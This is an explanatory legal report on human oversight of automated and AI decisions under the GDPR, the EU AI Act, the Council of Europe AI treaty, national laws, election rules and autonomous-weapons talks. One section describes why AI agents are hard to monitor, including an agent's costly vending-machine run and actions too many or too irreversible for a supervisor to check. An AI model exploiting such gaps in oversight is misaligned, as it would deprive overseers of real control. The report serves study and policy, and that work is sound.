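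Suppose software recommends dismissing a worker for low productivity, and a manager approves after looking at the screen for 40 seconds. The worker's legal rights depend on where she works and for whom.

| Rule | Does the manager's approval defeat her claim? | What the dispute would be about |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Yes, if the approval was meaningful | The manager's information and authority; how strongly the employer relied on a score |
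| UK Articles 22A and 22C | Yes, if the approval was meaningful | The same facts, including how far profiling produced the result |
| California's SB 947 | No, if the employer relied primarily on the software | Whether the manager corroborated the output |
| US due process | No, but it protects her only if she has a secure public job | Whether notice and a hearing let her test the score |

In Europe, *SCHUFA* narrows the gap by treating an influential score as the decision itself. But an employer can argue that its managers use the score as one factor among several, and only the employer's records would show how often they depart from it. In the United States, a hearing does little to help a teacher if the official who conducts it, like the teacher, cannot examine how the score was calculated.

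Legislators could protect more people by applying safeguards whenever software materially influences a decision. But such a rule would soon cover most administrative work, including letters that an official drafted with a language model and then carefully checked. California's threshold of primary reliance is a reasonable compromise, although employers will dispute what counts as primary.

The duty to corroborate should also be stricter. A manager told to corroborate a productivity score will look for evidence that supports it, and the easiest to find is the scanner log from which the software calculated the score. If the scanner was broken, the log and the score will match, but both will be wrong. The manager would be more likely to discover the fault if the law required at least one piece of evidence from outside the system, such as the worker's account of what happened that day.

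## What must makers and users of high-risk AI do to keep people in control?

An organisation can often avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person approve what its software proposes. But the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties for the systems it covers even if a person makes every final decision. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists, such as welfare, hiring and policing, or in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

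### Which systems the duties cover

The Act's list includes AI that public authorities use to judge whether someone qualifies for an essential benefit, or to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a tool that flags benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk, even though a case handler does the investigating, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Under the guidelines, a provider cannot stop the tool being high-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

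Article 6 exempts a listed system that only performs a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the outcome, unless it profiles people. The European Commission's examples of exempt systems include a chatbot that tells a case handler the claimant's age, but not one that answers legal questions about her eligibility. They also include software that summarises medical reports, as long as the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. This last example is optimistic, because an official with 72 seconds per case will probably read only the summary, and an omission in it could decide the claim.

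The Act may not cover simple software, since its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Probably none of the duties described below would have applied to Robodebt's averaging formula.

The guidelines are still a draft. They cover only classification, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. The Commission has yet to issue guidance on what the duties themselves require.

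### What the provider must build

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The amended text, which a law firm has set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
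- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The provider must enable each of these only "as appropriate and proportionate". It can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For a fraud score, that might mean a screen that shows which facts raised the score and which groups of claimants the tool gets wrong most often, and lets the case handler dismiss a flag as easily as accept it. The Dutch childcare model gave officials a high score without reasons, which a provider could hardly reconcile with the duty on interpretation.

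Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee. A provider can comply fully even if the buyer's staff never oversee the system.

### Two people for a face match

The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other physical features with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks, such as confirming that a traveller is the person in her passport. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The system's logs must identify those people and record the database searched and the image that produced the match.

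The word "separately" matters because if the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict, the pair may do little better than one person. If each reviewer would wrongly accept 30% of false matches, two who work independently will both accept only 9%.

However, the two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to arrest or deportation, and police and border agencies are among the main users of the technology. A government that wants the exception needs a law to support it, which opponents can contest in parliament or in court. Other safeguards still apply. For example, police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match from recorded footage.

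### One fraud-detection system from design to daily use

Suppose a company builds a tool that gives every benefit claim a fraud score, and a city's benefits office buys it in 2028, after the duties take effect.

| Step | Who owes the duty | What it must do | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Company | Assess the risks, test the tool and build in means of oversight | Technical documentation, kept for ten years |
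| Sale | Company | Check that the tool complies; tell the office how accurate it is, when it may fail and how people should oversee it | Declaration of conformity; instructions for use |
| Before first use | Office | Assess the effect on fundamental rights; confirm that the tool is in the EU database | Completed questionnaire, sent to the regulator; database entry |
| Staffing | Office | Assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | None specified |
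| Daily use | Office | Follow the instructions, monitor the tool and tell claimants that it is in use | Logs, kept for at least six months; notices to claimants |
| Suspected danger | Office | Stop using the tool; alert the company and the regulator | The alert |
| Harmful decision | Office | Explain it if the claimant asks | The explanation |

Article 27 requires some users of high-risk AI to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The office must describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool may affect, what could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the office will do if the harm occurs. It must send the result to the regulator but need not wait for approval. Since the 2026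 amendment, it can fill parts of the assessment with material from the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. This saves work, but an office could end up repeating its privacy analysis instead of examining the risk of wrongly stopped payments.

Robodebt's human check failed at staffing, which Article 26 addresses directly. The officer who approved Deanna Amato's debt was not allowed to rely on the correct income figures, and an officer in that position arguably lacks the "authority" that the article requires. But the Act doesn't specify what record would prove that staff have this authority. It also lets the office organise its own resources and sets no limit on how many cases one person may handle.

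Suppose the tool gives a woman's claim a score of 0.83 and a case handler suspends her payment the same day. Under Article 86 she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that a person took on the basis of the tool's output, so she has it even though a case handler was involved. That involvement might defeat a claim under Article 22. The Article 86 right applies only where EU law does not already give her the same right.

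The woman may learn from the explanation that her income and address raised the score. To find out whether the case handler looked at anything else, she would need the logs, which Article 86 does not entitle her to see. The Act requires the logs to record events that help to identify risks and monitor how the tool operates. For face recognition, they must also identify the human reviewers, but the Act has no equivalent rule for welfare. The office must keep logs for at least six months, so if she appeals in October, it may already have lawfully deleted those from March, unless another law required it to keep them longer. Many Robodebt claimants learned of their debts years after the period in question, so six months is far too short for benefits decisions.

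She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. The authority must take her complaint into account in its work, but the Act does not require it to rule on her case.

### The new timetable

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

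Systems already in use before December 2027 get more time. If the city's office starts using its tool in November 2027, the company and the office have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant change to the tool's design makes the duties apply sooner. A bank that launches a credit-scoring system on the same day may never have to comply if it doesn't significantly change the design. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid improving their systems afterwards.

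The postponement covers the chapter that classifies high-risk systems and sets the duties for them. Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter that has applied since 2 August 2026, so a claimant could argue that she already has this right. An agency could reply, more convincingly, that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

The European Union officially attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up regulators and procedures for checking products. The Commission also contributed. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on classification, when several governments had still not named their enforcement bodies.

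The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, and the EDPS responded to the plan in a joint opinion in January. They supported making the Act easier to apply but did not want that to weaken fundamental rights. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they also questioned the moveable deadline and recalled their 2021 objection to exempting systems already on the market. The final text sets fixed dates but keeps the exemption.

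The delay is easier to defend for providers than for deployers. A company that designs a system before the standards exist may have to rebuild it. But a benefits office doesn't need a technical standard to tell claimants that it scores them, or to give its case handlers the authority to disagree with the scores. The two regulators suggested that lawmakers consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency, but the amendment postponed everything, including the deployer's duty to inform claimants.

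### Standards that are still in draft

Article 14 doesn't define "effectively". The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Most providers of systems for the listed uses can assess their own compliance, so the standard will often be the most specific test applied.

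In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible, announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. A small group would finish the drafts, and a draft that did well in its public enquiry could skip the formal vote. Two drafts went out for comment in May 2026, one on risk management and one on logging, which is the first part of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The part on human oversight followed in August with the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which is open for comment until 7 October.

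The oversight draft has sections on how quickly a person must react, overloaded reviewers, testing for automation bias, and override functions. For face recognition, it covers ways to keep reviewers independent and to block matches that nobody has reviewed. These topics match many of the weaknesses that experiments have found. A requirement to test for automation bias would go further than Article 14, which only requires providers to help people stay aware of it. A claimant who wants to know what the draft requires has to buy it, which costs at least €105.20 from DIN.

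### Who can prevent automation bias?

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the legal duties do not match the causes of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Over-reliance among the deployer's staff depends partly on the system's design, which the provider controls, but also on their motivation and how their workplace is organised. Yet only the provider has a duty to enable awareness of automation bias. Even if the provider puts a warning on every screen, case handlers may still over-rely on the system if the deployer gives each of them 400 claims a day.

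One reply is that Article 26 fills the gap, because it requires deployers to give staff "necessary support" as well as training, and an office that overloads its staff has arguably not provided that support. The provider can also specify measures for the office to carry out. Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions for use, so if those instructions set a maximum of 40 claims a day per reviewer, the office must comply.

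This reply shows that the Act could work, but a company has little reason to write such an instruction, because a workload limit would make its product more expensive to use than a competitor's. A standard that set workload limits for all providers would remove that disadvantage, which is a good reason to set them in a standard. The 2026 amendment also weakened a general duty on deployers. They used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they only have to support the development of that understanding. The more specific duty to train people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

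Awareness of automation bias may also be the wrong thing to aim for, since the clinicians in the knee study knew about the bias and still made mistakes because of it. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the bias directly, and propose that standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

### Proving that oversight was effective

To determine whether automation bias affected a decision, a court has to know what the official would have decided without the software. Laux and Ruschemeier note that for many decisions, nobody can establish the right answer either. If a case handler agrees with a fraud score and the claimant's income records are ambiguous, the handler may have trusted the score too much or may have judged the records the same way.

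A regulator can avoid part of this difficulty by testing the whole arrangement instead of a single decision, as Langer and colleagues propose. The regulator also doesn't have to find all the evidence itself, because a provider must demonstrate on request that its system complies and hand over any logs it controls.

None of this helps the individual claimant much. The Act gives her no presumption in her favour when records are missing and no right to see the results of such tests, which may not exist anyway. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is, but the Act doesn't require a figure for how often people catch its mistakes. Requiring one would be a small change that would give courts and buyers something concrete to check.

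### AI agents that nobody can watch

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act suits software whose limits and risks stay roughly the same after release, which is not true of agents. They describe how the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with a second agent as its manager, did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Today's agents are more capable, but the example still shows a problem for Article 14, because the losses came from a long series of actions and a supervisor who checked one sale might have seen nothing wrong.

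The volume of work adds to the difficulty. If an agent handles 2,000 income reviews overnight and takes ten actions in each, a supervisor would need almost 28 hours to read them all at five seconds per action.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to watch every action a system takes. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy, which leaves room for limits set in advance, alerts and later review. The draft standard covers alerts and later review, and has a section on systems for which real-time intervention is technically impossible. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat an agent's linked actions as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk requirements by splitting the work into parts that look harmless.

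These measures work best for actions that someone can undo. A stop button cannot recall a letter telling an employer that a worker is under investigation. Article 14 requires that people can reverse a system's output. A sensible reading, which no court has yet considered, is that an agent should need approval before it does anything irreversible.

With general-purpose agents, the design duties can also fall on an organization that did not design the system. If a benefits office buys an ordinary office assistant and instructs it to look for fraud, the office changes the product's intended purpose and legally becomes its provider. The original company must normally help with information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers may not turn the product into a high-risk system. A software company can easily add that restriction to its terms, which would leave the office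 responsible for a system it cannot inspect.

### Canada, South Korea, Colorado and US federal agencies

Canada has the clearest rule on when a person must decide. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sorts systems into four levels of impact. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. The directive covers simple rule-based software, so it would apply to a formula like Robodebt's. But it is an internal government instrument. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, oversees compliance, and a claimant who wants a court to act must seek judicial review on ordinary grounds.

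South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, to have people manage and supervise it and to keep documents showing what they did. The requirement is broader and much less detailed than Article 14. The science ministry can investigate and order corrections, and a company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

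Colorado's 2024 act, as first passed, provides for human review after a decision has been made. Someone refused a job, a loan or housing can appeal if a high-risk system played a substantial part in the decision, and a person must review the appeal if technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. In 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026 to give itself time to revise the text.

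Under the Vought memorandum, US federal agencies had until April 2026 to put "suitable" oversight and the memorandum's other minimum practices in place or stop using the system. The public cannot enforce the oversight requirement.

A person harmed by a breach of the human-control duty cannot sue on that basis alone under any of these four instruments. Canada's rule would still be the easiest for an outsider to check, because it requires only that a person make the final decision. It would also be the easiest for a department to satisfy by simply having someone sign off. Articles 14 and 26 require much more of that person, and a regulator will need test results and staffing records to check whether an office has met those requirements.

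## Can respect for democracy be made a legal duty?

When a family's rent money stops, a court can measure the loss. When a government uses software to sideline parliament, or fake accounts distort an election, it is harder to say who may sue or what a court should order, because the harm is spread across the whole public. Several recent laws are nevertheless explicitly meant to protect democracy. Some state this as a principle, while others require procedures such as a written risk assessment.

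### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI. Article 5 of its Framework Convention requires each state to have measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine the "integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions and processes", including the separation of powers and judicial independence. States must also seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

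The words "seek to ensure" create a duty to try. Because a state may "adopt or maintain" measures, a government can argue that its existing laws are enough. In an explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) acknowledges that "democratic institutions and processes" has no agreed definition. It lists things that states may wish to protect, such as oversight of the executive, free elections and independent media.

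The treaty does not cover national defence. States do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although these must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. Research is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy. Like the EU AI Act, the treaty leaves out simple software that only follows rules written by people.

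States must apply the treaty to public bodies and to companies acting for them. They must also "address" the risks from other companies, but they can choose how and must declare their choice. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, such measures can be voluntary, so a government could probably rely in part on an industry code.

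Article 14 requires remedies for human rights violations. People must receive enough information to contest decisions that AI has "substantially informed". This is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it includes decisions that a person signs. But Article 14 provides no remedy for damage to democracy alone. If a government had AI write 4,000 amendments overnight and called a vote the next morning, this would plausibly undermine parliament's effectiveness, but a voter would struggle to show that it violated her human rights.

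Representatives of the participating states will monitor the treaty at a conference of the parties, which can recommend how to interpret it and help settle disputes amicably. Each state must report within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have an independent national body with the powers to oversee compliance. The treaty creates no court, whereas the Council of Europe's older human rights convention, on which the SyRI claimants relied, lets individuals take a state to a court in Strasbourg.

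The treaty is not yet in force. In late October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the UK and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. According to a legal article, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Four more are therefore needed, including three from member states, because the EU is not one. In *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), the civil society group ECNL urged the British government to ratify promptly.

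### Italy's Law 132

Italy put a similar principle into national law in October 2025. Under Article 3(4) of Law 132 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025), the use of AI must not prejudice the democratic conduct of institutional and political life, or the freedom of democratic debate from unlawful interference, whoever causes it. The armed forces and intelligence services are exempt from the rest of the law when they act for defence or national security, but they must still respect Article 3(4) and fundamental rights.

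An Italian voter who received fabricated campaign videos probably could not sue under Article 3(4) alone. The paragraph does not specify who owes the duty, what counts as prejudice, who may complain or what a court can order. Under Article 3(5), the law creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the EU AI Act, so a defendant could argue that Article 3(4) imposes no duty at all. Another provision assigns civil cases about how an AI system works to the main trial courts, but creates no new right to bring them.

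Anrò (2026), in *I principi generali della legge italiana sull'IA*, calls Article 3 "programmatic", a legal term for provisions that set aims, but writes that its principles become, or at least are meant to become, legal standards for judging the conduct of public bodies and companies. On that reading, someone who already has standing to challenge a ministry's system could cite Article 3(4) as an additional ground. Someone who has been refused a benefit by an agency would do better to cite Article 14 of the same law, which allows AI only to support administrative decisions and keeps a person solely responsible for them.

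In Verfassungsblog's *Italy's Constitutional Gamble* (2025), Matteo Paolanti asks who decides when AI prejudices democratic debate. He warns that without clear guidance from the courts and transparent enforcement, the principle that AI must not do so could become either merely symbolic or a tool for discretionary government control. The second danger is more serious because Italy's two national AI authorities, which deal with digital services and cybersecurity, are government agencies.

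Prosecutors can more easily use the criminal provisions of Italy's Law 132. Italy already punished anyone who used violence, threats or deception to stop people from exercising a political right or to make them exercise it against their will. Law 132 sets a penalty of two to six years in prison if the deception involves AI. Using a cloned voice to tell voters that their polling station has closed would be a clear example, because a prosecutor can identify the lie, the voter and the lost vote.

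### Duties to assess risks to elections

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. These risks include negative effects on elections and civic discourse. The companies must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. An independent auditor checks their compliance, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Commission can therefore penalise a company for a careless assessment without having to prove that its service changed an election result.

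The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters do not see directly, such as software that plans canvassing routes. A chatbot built to win over undecided voters would be high-risk, so from December 2027 its provider must enable human oversight. But nobody can read every conversation, and an overseer who works for the campaign may have little reason to stop a message that is winning votes.

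The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a general chatbot that millions of people ask about candidates is not high-risk under this heading, even if its answers sway more voters than a campaign's own tool.

### Romania's annulled election

The far-right, pro-Russian candidate Călin Georgescu unexpectedly came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared no spending. Declassified intelligence files described coordinated accounts that promoted him. The Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on 2 December. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, it annulled the whole election, as Eunews (2024) reported.

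The judges relied on their constitutional role in presidential elections, not on the DSA. They acted on their own initiative, and Georgescu had no hearing at which to contest the files. Later that month the investigative website Snoop reported that the National Liberals, a party in the government, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting him. The party said someone had hijacked the campaign. The report shows why a court should test such evidence before cancelling millions of votes, though it doesn't disprove foreign interference. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election in May 2025, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won.

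On 17 December 2024 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether TikTok had adequately assessed and reduced risks to elections (Fortune, 2024). According to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, its scope includes TikTok's policies on political advertising and its response to the regional and linguistic features of national elections. The investigation was still open in January 2026, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the Commission's "slowness of reaction" a danger to democracy. TikTok had meanwhile improved its detection and labelling of political accounts.

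The independent audit did not settle the matter either. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* reports that the auditor, KPMG, said it lacked the information to form an opinion on TikTok's 2024 risk assessment. KPMG wanted to know what benchmarks the Commission had used when it opened its case. An auditor that has to wait for the regulator's benchmarks cannot be an independent check, and the platform can fairly say it doesn't know what would have been enough.

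The Commission has made more progress in enforcing other duties. In December 2025 it issued its first DSA fine, €120 million against X for breaching transparency obligations, according to the Romanian communications regulator ANCOM, though that case had also taken two years. On the same day, TikTok made binding commitments about its public archive of advertisements. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* notes that such archives help researchers detect coordinated information operations during elections. It is much easier for a regulator to establish whether an advertisement is missing from an archive than whether a platform did enough to protect civic discourse.

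The Commission also issued preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026 over features outside the election case. Those in February concerned addictive design (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026), and those in July concerned the safety of children's accounts (Malta's data protection authority, IDPC, *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026).

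### Who decides what harms democracy?

The main objection to these laws is that an official who decides what harms democracy gains power over political speech. Officials usually owe their jobs to people with an interest in the next election. The Romanian judges may have acted honestly, but a government that controlled its courts could use the same reasoning to cancel an election it was about to lose.

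California's election deepfake laws show how quickly the problem arises. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls published a parody advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. Governor Gavin Newsom said such manipulation should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws against deceptive election content.

The first, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly spreading certain deceptive AI content with malice, mainly in the 120 days before an election. It covered content "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Parody needed a label at least as large as any other text in the video, and a label that size would have filled Kohls's screen. Candidates, election officials and anyone who received the content could sue. The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such content after users reported it.

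Kohls sued, and other plaintiffs, including X, later joined the litigation. In October 2024 federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck it down for violating free speech. He also struck down AB 2655 because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

AB 2839 had most of the elements that Article 3(4) of the Italian law lacks. It specified who owed the duty, who could sue and what a court could order. It failed because its test required a court to judge political content. Making such a law easier to enforce also makes it more dangerous to free speech, since a politician could use it to sue a critic during a campaign.

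Supporters of regulation reply that private companies already govern political debate online. A platform's recommendation software determines which candidate's videos reach millions of people, and voters can neither inspect the software nor vote out the platform's owners. On a republican view, this power is unaccountable even if the company uses it fairly. This is a good argument for public advertising archives and access for researchers, which expose how the platform uses its power, but a weaker one for letting officials choose what to remove. The DSA falls between these two approaches, because a company that faces a large fine for doing too little to protect "civic discourse" has a reason to remove lawful speech as well.

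Legislators can also ban a narrow class of lies about voting. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the US Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A judge can check whether such a message is true, for example whether it gives the right election date, without taking a political side.

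The objection is much weaker against duties on the state's own use of automated systems. For example, requiring a city to hold a vote before it lets software stop people's benefits doesn't take away anyone's freedom to speak.

### A city that wants to automate benefit checks

Suppose a city with 20,000 households on housing support wants software to compare their reported incomes with tax records and propose which payments to stop. The city expects to save €1.5 million a year. A national law could impose five requirements, none of which involves judging anyone's opinions. The costs below are rough assumptions.

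| Requirement | Cost to the city | What it would help prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The council votes on a written description of the method | €12,000 in staff time; four months' delay, worth €500,000 in savings | Officials or contractors changing who gets paid without elected approval |
| An entry in a public register | €20,000 a year | A system that claimants and their lawyers don't know exists |
| The permission expires after three years unless the council renews it | €180,000 a year to keep three caseworkers who can do the checks themselves | A system that continues because nobody can replace it |
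| An independent auditor reports to the council | €54,000 a year | The benefits department missing or hiding a high error rate |
| A panel of 15 claimants reviews the plan | €29,000 for each three-year permission | Mistakes that are obvious to claimants but not to designers |

The German constitutional court already requires parliament itself to decide whether to allow voting machines. The city council's vote would be most useful if it permitted only the method described in the proposal. Suppose the council approves a comparison of monthly incomes, but the software instead spreads a year's pay evenly over 12 months. The resulting decisions would have no legal authority, and a court could annul them without considering whether averaging harms democracy. Under such a rule, the Australian Cabinet's approval of Robodebt would not have covered averaging, because the proposal did not mention it.

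Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites existing public registers of automated systems in Chile, Connecticut, Helsinki and Amsterdam, but cautions that disclosures are often too long and complex for individuals to use. The registers work only where journalists, campaign groups and lawyers read them. The law could give these groups more reason to read them by making registration a condition of lawful use, so that a claimant could have a decision set aside if the system was unregistered.

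An expiry date, or sunset clause, is less effective if the city has lost the people who used to do the work. Bogiatzis-Gibbons reports that the automation and loss of skills in social work remained after Kentucky withdrew an error-prone fraud detection system. This is why most of the cost of the sunset clause in the table is for caseworkers. The city would also need a contract that lets it keep its data and leave the supplier without a large penalty, or councillors would have little choice but to renew.

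The audit figure assumes that the auditor spends half an hour rechecking each of 1,800 files, or 900 hours in total, at €60 an hour. To avoid KPMG's difficulty, the council would have to set the benchmark when it votes, for example that the city must wrongly stop no more than one payment in 200. The council should also choose and pay the auditor, because a benefits department could otherwise drop an auditor who kept finding errors.

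Panel members might spot problems that a technical audit would miss. Grant applicants, for example, could have warned South Africa's officials against counting every bank deposit as income. Critics usually object that such panels know too little and take power from elected bodies. Bogiatzis-Gibbons answers that legislation can set a panel's task and time limit, and that members can hear from competing experts so that no single expert captures the panel. In the city, the panel would only advise, but the council would have to answer its recommendations in writing before the vote.

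Together the five requirements would cost about €800,000 over three years, plus the €500,000 lost to the delay. The city would still keep about €3.2 million of its expected €4.5 million. However, the three annual costs total €254,000, which would exceed the savings from a tool that saves €200,000 a year. A legislature should therefore reserve the full set for systems that can stop, reduce or reclaim payments, and require only a register entry for minor ones. Bogiatzis-Gibbons similarly accepts that democratic decisions are costly and that the public cannot deliberate about thousands of unimportant algorithms.

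The law would also have to settle who can sue. If only claimants whose payments have been stopped can sue, nobody can challenge an unauthorised system until it has harmed someone. The law could instead let any resident ask a court whether the council voted, whether the entry exists and whether the permission has expired. This would add few difficult cases, because courts could answer most of those questions from documents.

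A council can also vote openly for a harsh system. People on housing support are a minority in most cities, and councillors may gain votes by being strict with them. If the council knowingly approves a method that wrongly stops 2% of payments, voters can find out who supported it, but affected families will still need their rights to reasons, a fair hearing and equal treatment to get their money back.

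## Can law keep armed force under human control?

People whom an armed force targets or watches have much less recourse than benefits claimants. Secrecy hides the decision from them, and courts are reluctant to hear their cases. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed a father's lawsuit to stop the US government from killing his son, an American citizen in Yemen whom officials regarded as a terrorist leader. The judge held that the father lacked standing and that the question belonged to the political branches. A US drone strike killed the son the next year. Also in 2010, a federal appeals court refused to decide whether the United States had wrongly bombed a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998.

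Faster targeting makes human review harder. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. At ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. An army could assign 21 officers to that work, so the pace doesn't prove that the checks were poor, but outsiders have no way to learn how long anyone spent on them.

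A 1977 treaty on the laws of war requires its parties to review whether each new weapon would be lawful, but each state reviews its own weapons. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) notes that no state has published such a review of an AI-driven cyber tool. Punishing commanders afterwards is also difficult. In 2004 the appeal judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a superior is responsible for subordinates' crimes only if information available to him gave notice of them, and that knowing of a general risk was not enough. A machine that acts in seconds may give no such warning before it does harm. The International Criminal Court's statute is broader and makes a commander liable if he "should have known", but the United States, Russia and China have not joined that court.

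### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties whose separate protocols restrict arms such as blinding lasers. Most supporters of new rules want a two-tier approach, in which states would ban the systems that nobody could use lawfully and limit all others, for example by restricting where and for how long they may operate.

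The main disagreement about the first tier is over how much it should cover. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, and also any that target people. The second ban would rule out a drone that hunts soldiers by their body heat, however accurate it was. China has long proposed a ban on "unacceptable" systems but defines them very narrowly. A system counts as unacceptable only if, among other things, it cannot be stopped once it starts, and few armies would want such a weapon.

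Diplomats have also argued for years over the words "control" and "judgment". Suppose a commander sends drones to attack any armoured vehicle within ten square kilometres over the next two hours, and the drones then lose radio contact. The commander has exercised judgment about the place, the time and the type of target, but can no longer control what happens if refugees arrive in old army trucks. The United States prefers "judgment" because it leaves room for such weapons. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which they brought into the debate in 2013. The chair of the UN expert group tried to satisfy both with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper on that phrase.

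The expert group's final report, adopted in early September 2026, states that compliance with international law requires both human control and judgement. But IANS reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day removing the provisions that would have specified what those words require. They deleted requirements that a person review targets identified by AI before an attack and that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable". They also deleted references to explainability and traceability, which would help investigators establish why a system chose a target and who was responsible. Without these provisions, a state could accept the report without changing any of its weapons.

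### The Review Conference of November 2026

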